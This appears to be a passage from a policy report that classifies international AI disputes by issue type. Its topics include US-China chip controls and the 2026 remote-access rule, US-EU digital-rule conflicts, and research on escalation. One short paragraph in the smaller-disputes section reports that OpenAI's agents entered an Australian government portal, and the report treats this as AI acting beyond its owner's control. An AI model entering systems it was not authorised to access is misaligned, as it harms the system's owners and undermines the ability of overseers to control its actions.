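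Beijing rejects the third premise. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their political system, and opposes "drawing ideological lines" to hold others back. This position is convenient for a government that restricts political speech, but the democratic-lead argument also gives Chinese leaders a real reason for alarm. It describes a coalition that thinks their kind of government shouldn't hold great power and plans to gain a decisive advantage over it. If those leaders also believe the first premise, they have the motive for sabotage or preventive attack described earlier. When Americans argue more openly for the third premise, they make the fourth harder to satisfy.

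Some critics in democratic countries doubt that a democracy with dominant AI would remain democratic. A president who controlled such a system might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can now refuse an illegal order. Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse these systems and wants limits on their domestic use. His company also competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

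How governments treat other democracies is better evidence of their motives than what advocates say. The US chip rule of January 2025 put Poland in the capped group, which would not have happened if regime type were what mattered to Washington. The United States may have feared that chips would leak from less tightly controlled markets, or wanted to keep the lead for itself and a few close partners. A German or a Pole could accept all four premises and still ask whether an American lead is a democratic one.

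### Disputes between democracies

The dispute between the United States and the European Union over digital rules makes that question harder to dismiss. Most of the dispute is about two European laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for very large platforms, called "gatekeepers", and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to address illegal content and wider risks to society. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems based on their risk.

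The threats grew in the summer of 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026) reports that on 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, with €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictive practices in its app store. The next day Trump announced an "immediate" investigation under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. He promised that the fines would be "entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. European regulators replied that the DMA applies equally to every gatekeeper.

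Four months later, Washington had done less than it had threatened. On 28 November, Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open the investigation formally. That week Washington proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods, with 20% as an alternative, but National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that it based them on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules.

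António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, has meanwhile proposed a 3% levy on certain digital revenues of large companies, and the US State Department called it discriminatory, according to Boursorama's *Taxe numérique : les Etats-Unis s'opposent au projet de l'UE* (2026). The levy needs the consent of all 27 member states, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, opposes it. The summit that discussed it ended without agreement on the EU's budget, and leaders will return to the matter in December, according to the Greek news site Debater, drawing on Politico.

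American pressure has had some effect. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* reports that the Financial Times quoted a European official as saying that Brussels avoids needless provocation over technology. The EU's most senior competition official, however, denied that politics keeps it from opening cases. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, sees a "chilling effect" on enforcement since Trump's return. In IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno* (2026), he adds that the Republican defeat in the midterm elections has weakened Washington's bargaining position, but that it is too early to say whether Europe's leaders will now enforce the rules in full.

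Much of this dispute is about money and jurisdiction. A 3% levy, for example, has nothing to do with free speech or democracy. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer objected to the DMA over forced technology transfer, unreasonable fines and risks to users' privacy, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. The Biden administration had also worried that the DMA would fall mainly on American companies, so that complaint has outlasted a change of government in Washington, as one would expect if the issue is real. Alemanno claims the EU's right to make its own rules when he describes competition decisions as ordinary regulation of its own market, not trade measures.

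The quarrel over speech looks more ideological. Trump's officials accuse the EU of censoring political opinions through the DSA, and in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The ban earns no American company any money, so it is better evidence of an ideological dispute than another tariff threat would be, though it isn't conclusive, because frightening regulators could still help the platforms. American critics also fear that companies will apply European speech rules worldwide to save the cost of running two systems. The rules would then spread through company policy, a kind of contagion that doesn't require sympathisers.

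AI itself divides the United States and Europe less than one might expect. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. The EU has since delayed and softened parts of its AI rules. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, finds that the two sides are gradually converging on AI governance even as they quarrel over free speech and trade. He traces much of the distrust to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, a dispute unrelated to technology.

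So ideological issues can also arise between similar regimes. The United States and the EU's members all hold competitive elections, yet their governments disagree sharply about how far a state may regulate political speech online. Haas's concept allows for this because it concerns leaders' beliefs, which can diverge under similar constitutions and quickly converge again. The next American president could drop the censorship complaint on taking office, but would probably still object to the levy.

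## Classifying a mixed dispute: China's access to American AI chips

The United States and China have quarrelled over American AI chips since 2022, and both have changed policy several times. These changes make it hard to classify the dispute as one over security, status or ideology alone, but they also give analysts many actions to compare with what officials say.

### Controls, reversals and a truce

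In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, justified the rule by saying that advanced chips were "critical for military advantage". Nvidia designed new chips that fell just outside the limits. BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover them, and Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

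The 2023 rules also required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use at a branch in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement has applied since November 2023. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American controls to more foreign-made goods, and China announced its minerals ban the day after BIS released the rule.

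The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, perhaps partly because of Lutnick's remark about second-rate chips.

China's restrictions on rare earth exports led to a truce between the two governments. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced export controls on rare earths that were much broader than those of April and covered some goods made in other countries. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October controls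 for the same period. The main American chip controls stayed in place.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but would now consider each application on its merits. According to the Federal Register, the conditions include limiting shipments of each product to China to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that the order won't take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

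Meanwhile, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as demand fell in China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches, but renting was still possible. China's commerce ministry protested, though Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) cites lawyers who said the guidance mostly clarified existing law.

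### The rule of 19 November

BIS announced a rule on renting chips in mid-November 2026. It took effect on publication on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives, or will give, companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The list consists of Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea (full list in Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

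Suppose a company in Poland orders 5,000 H100 chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI laboratory in Hangzhou. At roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, the laboratory would get 16,000,000 TPP, so the seller needs a licence to supply the data centre. If the Polish company rents out only 700 chips, the total is 11,200,000 TPP and the control doesn't apply. The company can't avoid the limit by renting out 400 chips at each of two sites that operate as a single pool, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

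Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains how the rule covers other ways round the limit. A customer in Singapore that trains a model for a Beijing company counts as Chinese for this purpose. A data centre operator needs permission to take on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Sellers must ask operators who their customers are and who owns those customers, and if an operator won't answer, BIS will presume the seller knew of a prohibited use. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

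The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. The requirement applies whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions.

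Twelve million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA repeats. That is a small part of a modern data centre. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 750 such chips. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing, so the limit is high enough for small businesses but too low for a laboratory that wants to compete at the frontier.

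Katten notes that BIS will judge licence applications for remote access case by case, while still presuming that it will refuse most direct sales to China. The difference could make sense on security grounds, since the owner of a rented chip can cut off the user, which is hard to do once a chip is in China.

BIS also makes the doubtful claim that its 2023 rules already covered at least some of this renting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips abroad until the new rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

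### How much China relies on rented chips

A study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The estimate predates the new rule, and it can't show how much of that compute Chinese companies could replace.

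Losing that third may matter disproportionately, because the rented chips are among the best. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, China's top laboratories have kept relying on Nvidia hardware to build their flagship models, especially in the demanding early stages of training, and many used data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most of this access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models.

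Huawei will struggle to fill the gap soon. It planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, and American controls on chip-making machines limit how quickly it can expand. Many of those chips are in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia that has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one. But DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, China's dependence on Nvidia will look less serious than the third implies.

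### What each side says is at stake

The American government mainly cites security. According to Holland & Knight, the rule aims to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The press release from BIS (2026) adds that the United States is the "global leader" in the technology and wants the world to adopt it for legitimate commercial purposes. This short official statement therefore mentions security, status and commerce.

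Members of Congress combine these claims too. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said that the best American chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Calling China an enemy expresses a concern about security, but wanting to protect a lead could be about security or status.

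China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson accused the United States of having "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry also said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and disrupted global supply chains. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests".

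Taken at face value, these are complaints about trade, jurisdiction and a broken understanding. The statement mentions security at the end, as something China will defend. It doesn't mention rank or socialism, but that proves little, since a government that felt humiliated would have good reason to talk about market rules instead.

### Applying the three tests

The tests need to be applied to each government separately, because the United States objects to China's use of the chips, while China objects to the American controls.

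The harmlessness test gives a fairly clear result for the United States, because the rule treats Chinese companies' computing differently depending on its use. The rule doesn't apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer. A Chinese shopping site can rent far more than 750 chips for this purpose, provided the supplier reports it to BIS. If the same system generates text, pictures or software, the exception no longer applies. Washington lets Chinese companies use its chips when it thinks the use is harmless, as one would expect if its concern is security.

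The exception is not conclusive, however, because recommender systems don't threaten America's place at the top of the AI rankings either, and Nvidia's partners still earn money from them. A better test would be a Chinese model that could win international prizes but was plainly useless for weapons, hacking or economic growth. If Washington refused chips for that model too, it would be protecting its rank. Such a model is unlikely to exist, because the general abilities that win prizes also make a model useful.

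A public concession of rank would probably not satisfy the United States. If Xi announced that America led the world in AI, American officials would welcome it, but China could still use the same chips to train the same models. Washington also pursues chips that China may have obtained secretly, which can add to China's power but not to its rank while they stay hidden. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2024 over possible diversion of chips, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

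The same-values test gives mixed results. Washington lets companies in Japan and Germany buy chips that it denies to China, but it now requires licences for Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. BIS seems to have chosen the five countries because of the risk of diversion, not their form of government. If China became a democracy, American officials would probably worry less about what it might do with its data centres. Ideology therefore affects how Washington judges the danger, but there is little sign that it is a separate issue in this dispute.

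For China, the harmlessness test depends on what the United States could do with its lead. If Washington could prove that it would never use AI to attack, coerce or outgrow China, Chinese generals would have less to fear, but Chinese companies would still want the chips. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year to almost 61 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and the company warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. China would still object, though less strongly, so its objection seems to be partly commercial.

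The autumn summits suggested that status is unlikely to be China's only concern, although a rule that lists China with North Korea may still offend it.

It is hard to imagine a supplier with China's values, but the Soviet Union is a rough historical comparison. In 1959 it broke its promise to help China, a fellow communist state, build an atomic bomb and refused to send a prototype. The next year it withdrew its experts, and China went on to build the bomb itself. Shared ideology didn't make China content to depend on a foreign supplier. The comparison is imperfect because the two communist parties were already quarrelling over doctrine, but it suggests that Beijing would object to controls like these from almost any government.

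Jurisdiction is a more plausible source of this dispute than ideology. Chinese regulators' campaign against Nvidia chips in 2025 shows that Beijing is willing to keep American chips out of China when the decision is its own. Beijing may also have preferred its companies to rent chips abroad, because chips in Malaysia can train Chinese models without taking customers from Huawei in China.

### Conduct that doesn't fit the claims

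The American claim about security is hardest to reconcile with the payments. If the H200 could help China's armed forces threaten the United States, giving the US Treasury 25% of the price would not reduce that threat. The simplest explanation is that Trump saw the sales mainly as a source of money and goodwill.

The administration gave another explanation in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026): Trump allowed the H200 sales to "strengthen national security". Supporters of this view argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will be slower to develop their own, and that Washington can use this dependence as leverage. The argument has some merit, but renting also made Chinese companies depend on American chips, and the November rule restricts renting. Both policies could serve security only if Washington could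 distinguish useful dependence from dangerous dependence. It might want China to depend on older chips but not the newest, yet the November rule covers the H200 too.

If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s to American customers, the January policy would allow up to 50,000 to go to China. Those chips would provide about 67 times the amount of computing that triggers a licence requirement when Chinese companies rent it. The sales also require a licence, so BIS could still refuse most of them, but a government that simply wanted to keep this much computing away from China would not have set such a high limit.

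If security is at stake, that limit suggests that Washington may fear being overtaken in power. A chip that helps Chinese hackers attack a power station is just as dangerous however many chips American companies have, but a government that fears being overtaken cares how much compute each side has. Trump's suggestion that China might get Blackwell chips once better ones exist fits this fear too. Both would also fit a wish to stay first, and the limit also helps American companies that want the same chips.

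China's conduct doesn't match its claims either. The commerce ministry appeals to market rules, but China uses its own export controls to pressure other governments. China also didn't carry out the ministry's threat at once. Five days after the rule took effect, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing may have judged that it would lose more by retaliating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought China urgently needed to stop further American controls and would rely on Xi's relationship with Trump to do it. Such restraint is better evidence of what China thinks it can gain by waiting than of how much it wants the chips.

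The timing of the American rule raises a different doubt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after revelations of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. NPR had not verified the claims, and Beijing rejects them. Huang had personally lobbied Trump to loosen chip controls, so his departure weakened opposition to a stricter rule. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

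The scandal helps explain why officials acted in November, but the issue predates the scandal. Two administrations from different parties have restricted Chinese access to these chips, and the Megaspeed investigation began two years before Huang resigned.

### Different issues in the same chips

The United States mainly fears that China will overtake it or use AI against it, though it also wants to sell chips and stay first. China wants to avoid depending on a rival that can cut off its supply, and its companies want to make money. Both governments see the chips as a security issue, but their fears call for different remedies. For example, an inspection confirming that a data centre in Malaysia trained only medical models could reassure Washington, but it would not help Beijing, which needs to know that the chips will still be available next year.

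These issues have also changed. In 2022 the American government emphasised military advantage. In 2025 it treated chips as something to sell and to bargain over, and late in 2026 it returned to security, at least for rented chips. For China, foreign supply seems to have started as a mostly commercial matter and become a security one. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips because they were good. Each new restriction gave the Chinese government another reason to treat domestic chips as necessary for national security. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair of a US congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders think they "cannot" depend on the democratic world's technologies. He supports tighter controls, so his account needs some caution, but it fits the money and effort China has put into Huawei.

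An analyst therefore has to state the period each classification covers. Calling the US-China chip dispute a security dispute fairly describes Washington's position in October 2022, but it is incomplete for August 2025, when the most visible American demand was for 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China.

### Calling a matter one of security

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's theory of securitisation, which they set out with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes what happens when leaders call an issue a matter of security. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation, called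 a securitising move.

The chip rule shows some of this on a small scale. American agencies normally publish a proposed regulation, collect comments and then decide on the final version. BIS put this rule into force on the day of publication and then gave companies 60 days to comment. American law allows this because export controls concern national security and foreign policy. This is hardly an emergency power, but it meant that the owner of a data centre in Thailand had to comply with the rule before being able to object.

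Securitisation also makes bargaining harder. A minister who has told voters that a chip endangers the nation will have trouble allowing its sale a year later, even for a good price. Trump did allow such sales, but he changed the argument, claiming that they made the country safer. Congress was harder to persuade, and by November 2026 some members were considering a law that would let them block particular export licences.

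The Chinese ministry's complaint that Washington has "generalized" national security is an objection to securitisation. Global Times reported a similar complaint from the foreign ministry in October, when the United States banned government agencies from using DeepSeek. But Beijing also invokes national security when doing so serves its interests, as it did when it gave national security as a reason for its minerals ban in December 2024.

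Buzan and Wæver's theory is meant to explain how people come to treat something as a security issue, not to settle whether the danger is real. A false alarm can change policy as much as a justified one. In the chip dispute, Washington's fear seems genuine enough to survive a change of president. But the language of security has also made it easier to pass rules that protect America's lead, and harder for either side to give way. It may also have helped make chip supply a security issue for China, by convincing Beijing that it could lose access at any time.

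### Three smaller disputes

*Copying American models.* In the dispute over distillation, or training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, the clearest American issue is commercial, because a company such as Anthropic loses customers when a rival copies its product cheaply. It is also a security issue if copying helps China catch up in dangerous capabilities. To separate the commercial issue from the security one, one could ask whether Washington would drop its objection if Moonshot AI paid Anthropic a licence fee. If it still objected, money would not be the whole issue. One could also ask whether it would object as strongly to copying by a French company, though a French copy would frighten it less for several reasons. China's issues are probably its own commercial interest and its claim to decide for itself what its companies may do.

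Some American models are so good at finding software flaws that their developers limit who can use them, and allied governments have asked for access. An ally has a strong security reason to ask, because it wants to fix the software in its power stations and banks before an attacker finds the same flaws. Washington has a security reason to be careful, because each additional user makes a leak more likely. The United States could offer to run the model itself and send the ally a list of flaws to fix. An ally that accepted would show that it mainly wanted protection. One that insisted on direct access might care about its rank among America's friends, but it might also be unwilling to show a foreign power where its networks are weak.

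OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal. Australia is a close ally of the United States and has little reason to suspect an American attack, so it most likely fears AI systems that their owner can't control. Australia's objection should lapse if OpenAI could prove that its agents would not do this again. Jurisdiction is also an issue, since Australia will want its own law to apply to its computers. This would become a dispute between governments if Australia went beyond complaining to OpenAI and demanded that the United States regulate the company more strictly. The United States would then probably be concerned about jurisdiction and the interests of its AI industry.

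The table lists these classifications beside two disputes from the discussion of ideology. Confidence refers to the main issues and is lower where the evidence is mostly public statements.

| Object | Parties | Issue for each party | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips, bought or rented | United States and China | United States: security, chiefly being overtaken, with commerce and rank. China: security of supply, commerce and jurisdiction, perhaps rank | Fairly high for American security; moderate for China |
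| Copying of American models | United States and China | United States: commerce and security. China: commerce and jurisdiction | Moderate |
| Restricted cyber-capable models | Allied governments and United States | Allies: security, perhaps status or independence. United States: security | Moderate for security; low for status |
| Agents in an Australian government portal | Australia and, if Canberra involves it, United States | Australia: security (accident) and jurisdiction. United States: probably jurisdiction and commerce | Moderate for Australia; low for United States |
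| DeepSeek's handling of personal data | South Korea and China | South Korea: data protection under its own law. China: probably commerce | Fairly high for South Korea; low for China |
| European digital rules | United States and European Union | United States: commerce, with ideology over speech. European Union: jurisdiction | Fairly high for commerce and jurisdiction; moderate for ideology |

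## Whether the type of issue predicts escalation

The United States fears that China will overtake it using American chips, while its dispute with Europe over digital rules is mostly about money and jurisdiction. If the type of issue predicted escalation, diplomats could use that difference to judge which dispute is more likely to escalate. There have been too few AI disputes to test this, so the best evidence comes from two centuries of disputes over land, rivers and fishing grounds.

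### Land, seas and rivers

Hensel and colleagues compared 244 claims up to 2001, mostly in the Americas and Europe. Of these, 122 were to territory, 86 to maritime zones and 36 to rivers. They followed each pair of claimants year by year, recording whether either state threatened or used force over the claim and whether the two tried to settle it peacefully.

The data include 318 threats or uses of force, 205 over territory, 94 over the sea and 19 over rivers. These totals exaggerate the difference between types of issue, because the data cover many more years of territorial claims. For every 100 years that a pair of states spent disputing territory, there were about 3.4 such incidents, compared with 3.0 for maritime claims and 2.5 for river claims.

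The team used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Territorial claims were more likely than maritime ones to lead to force, but the difference between territorial and river claims could have been due to chance. Once the model included each pair of states' recent fights and failed talks over the same claim, the gap between territorial and maritime claims disappeared. Hensel and colleagues conclude that territory is more likely to produce a first confrontation, but that the type of claim makes little difference afterwards.

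This means that once a dispute has turned violent, knowing its type adds little to a forecast. Territory may still contribute to violence. If a quarrel over land causes a first fight, and that fight causes later ones, then holding past fights constant hides part of the effect of land.

The value of the claim predicted escalation better than its type did. For all three types, the yearly chance of force rose from about 1% at the bottom of the twelve-point index of how much a claim matters to the two states to between 4% and 5% at the top. A militarised dispute in the previous year more than doubled the risk, from 2.1% to 5.0%, while a failed attempt at peaceful settlement raised it only from 2.2% to 2.6%.

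Frederick and colleagues found a similar pattern in their worldwide data on territorial claims. States threatened or used force in 42% of the claims, and 28% led to deaths. The figures were 18% and 7% for the least valuable claims, and 53% and 40% for the most valuable. So the value of the land made a large difference, but states never threatened or used force in nearly half of the most valuable claims.

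Paul Senese and John Vasquez started at a later stage, with disputes in which a state had already threatened or used force. According to Gold's *Foreign Policy Revisionism in the Post-WWII Era* (2018), they found in *The Steps to War* (2008) that disputes over territory were deadlier and more likely to become wars than disputes over policy or regime. They theorize that a territorial quarrel becomes dangerous when governments respond by seeking allies, building up arms and confronting each other repeatedly, with each step making the next more likely. On this account, how governments handle the quarrel matters as well as its subject.

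In a 2006 study, Karen Rasler and William Thompson asked how contested territory combines with strategic rivalry, in which two governments see each other as threatening competitors. PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Contested Territory and Rivalry Often Begin Together*, reports that the rivalry and the territorial contest frequently began at the same time. The sequence the two researchers had expected, in which contested territory leads to a clash and the clash to a rivalry, was uncommon. Contested territory between neighbours who were already rivals was the combination that best predicted militarised disputes and wars, even after allowing for types of government and for whether either state was a major power.

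### Rank, ideology and accumulated quarrels

These studies sort disputes by object or demand, so they don't directly show whether security, status or ideology is the most dangerous issue. The closest distinction in the territorial data is between tangible value, such as minerals, and intangible value, such as a historical tie. Frederick and colleagues found that the average intangible score of new claims rose from 2.9 out of 6 in the nineteenth century to 4.2 after the Cold War. The share of claims that led to deaths rose from 23% to 33% around the world wars, then fell to 13% after the Cold War. Claims therefore didn't become steadily deadlier as their intangible value rose, though the most recent claims had had much less time to turn violent.

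Research on status looks more alarming. Renshon linked status deficits to a higher risk of war. He also found that starting or winning a conflict tended to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years, which gives a dissatisfied government a reason to fight. But he measured how dissatisfied a state was, not what its disputes were about. A government that feels slighted may start a war over an island, and most data sets would record that as a territorial dispute.

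Richard Ned Lebow tried to identify motives directly in *Why Nations Fight* (2010), which examines 94 wars since 1648. He classified 58% of the motives he found as standing, which is close to what this report calls status, and only 18% as security. These are judgements about what rulers wanted, and other historians would classify some motives differently. Lebow also studied only wars. If standing was just as common a motive in disputes that ended peacefully, knowing that a dispute was about standing wouldn't help predict war.

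The evidence on ideology mostly concerns differences between governments. In *The Effects of Political Similarity on the Onset of Militarized Disputes*, Suzanne Werner (2000) found that states with similar political systems were less likely to clash between 1816 and 1985. This supports Haas's view that ideological distance makes other states look threatening. Werner's finding doesn't show that disputes about ideology are especially dangerous, because a republic and a monarchy that distrust each other may fight over something other than ideology, such as a river.

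The number of issues may matter more than their type. David Dreyer (2010), in *Issue Conflict Accumulation and the Dynamics of Strategic Rivalry*, found that rivals become more likely to fight as the issues between them accumulate. The United States and China now quarrel over chips, copied models, tariffs, minerals and Taiwan, so his finding would be a reason for concern even if each dispute were manageable alone. However, governments that already expect to fight may also look for more things to quarrel about.

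### What the comparisons can't separate

Researchers usually decide what a dispute was about after they know how it ended. A hill looks important once two armies have fought over it, and since armies capture land in order to win, a careless coder could classify almost any war as territorial. Lebow's coding of motives has no safeguard against this, but Hensel and colleagues start from official claims, and their index relies mostly on facts that a war doesn't create, such as whether the land is an offshore island.

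A harder problem is that rivals, who are more likely to fight over any issue, may also dispute some issues more often than others. Suppose rivals fight in 10% of their disputes and other states in 1%, whatever the issue. If rivals account for 60 of every 100 territorial disputes but only 20 of every 100 policy disputes, the territorial disputes will produce 6.4 fights on average and the policy disputes 2.8. Territorial disputes will then appear more than twice as likely to lead to fighting, even though the issue has no effect.

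Real disputes could easily work this way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research showing that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict. Rasler and Thompson find that rivalry and territorial contests often begin together, which makes it even harder to tell which is the cause. Their statistical model gives territory a role alongside rivalry, but it can't rule out that some older hostility produced both.

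The comparison also depends on what territory is compared with, which is usually the catch-all category of "policy". Gold calls the definition of this category "vague enough to mean almost anything". He divided the policy disputes of 1993 to 2001 into those over power, interdependence and norms, and found that they had different causes. Sharing a border made disputes over power and interdependence more likely, but not disputes over norms. We can therefore learn little about any one kind of policy dispute from an average for the whole category.

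Gold also reports that after the Cold War, more policy disputes than territorial disputes caused deaths. This doesn't contradict Senese and Vasquez, because policy disputes are more common, so more of them can cause deaths even if each one is less likely to.

The findings that hold up against these objections are fairly modest. States fight more over things they value highly, and they are more likely to fight if they have fought recently. Disputes over land between neighbouring rivals are especially likely to escalate. None of the studies compares security, status and ideological issues across a full set of disputes, including peaceful ones, so nobody has yet shown that one of the three is more likely to escalate than the others.

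### Chips compared with land

Even the findings about territory may not carry over to AI. An army can seize a province, hold it and gain from it for generations. It could capture a data centre, but the chips would be outdated within a few years. A spy who copies a model's weights doesn't take them away from the owner. An attacker can therefore use force to deny AI to a rival more easily than to acquire it, which makes export controls, theft and sabotage more natural tools than invasion. People also often see territory as part of their homeland, but few see computer hardware that way.

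Chips resemble land in one respect, because holding them may make a state stronger later. That is the source of the commitment problem, so the problem should not be dismissed in disputes over chips.

River disputes may be a better comparison. The United States can restrict China's supply of chips without crossing a border, much as an upstream state can reduce a river's flow, and China has similar leverage over minerals. Hensel and colleagues found that river claims attracted the most attempts at peaceful settlement, with a yearly chance of 11% to 23% depending on the river's value, compared with 7% to 17% for territory. They suggest that governments can share a river or develop it together without handing over land. However, the river sample is small, and controlling a river does not offer a state the prospect of becoming the strongest in the world, as advanced AI might.

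The closest precedent for that fear is a dispute over weapons of mass destruction, which Gold places among policy disputes about power. The United States cited such weapons as one reason for invading Iraq in 2003, but found no stockpiles afterwards. So a dispute over a feared capability can escalate to war without any territorial claim, even when the fear is mistaken. Unlike Iraq, however, China could do a great deal to retaliate against the American homeland.

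### AI disputes on the ladder

The table places the six disputes classified earlier on the ladder of escalation, by the costliest step that any party has taken.

| Dispute | Main issues | Highest step | Are the parties rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, United States and China | Security, commerce | Retaliation: China's minerals ban, now suspended | Yes |
| Copying of models, United States and China | Commerce, security | Protest, with threats on both sides | Yes |
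| Digital rules, United States and European Union | Commerce, jurisdiction, ideology over speech | Restriction: American entry ban on a former commissioner | No |
| DeepSeek's data handling, South Korea and China | Data protection | Restriction: a halt to new downloads, since lifted | No |
| Cyber-capable models, allies and United States | Security | Requests for access, below protest | No |
| Agents in an Australian portal | Security (accident), jurisdiction | No dispute between governments yet | No |

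The type of issue doesn't predict how far these disputes have escalated. The chip dispute, which is about security, has gone furthest, but Australia and the allies who want cyber-capable models also have security concerns, and their disputes have hardly escalated. South Korea's complaint about personal data reached restriction, which is further than the American complaint about copying has gone.

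Rivalry predicts escalation slightly better than the type of issue does, because the only case of retaliation is between rivals. But in their dispute over copying, the same rivals have so far mostly exchanged accusations. Washington may find it harder to punish copying than to withhold chips, since it would first have to show which company copied what. The chip dispute is also about four years old, while the copying dispute grew serious only in the summer of 2026.

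China could retaliate against the chip controls partly because it had a near-monopoly on gallium. Poland also disliked the January 2025 chip caps but had no comparable leverage. Similarly, the dispute over binding rules for autonomous weapons hasn't gone beyond protest, partly because the countries that want the rules have little to withhold. Still, states with leverage don't always use it. China put heavy economic pressure on South Korea in 2017 over an American missile-defence system but didn't retaliate over DeepSeek's app, which presumably mattered much less to Beijing.

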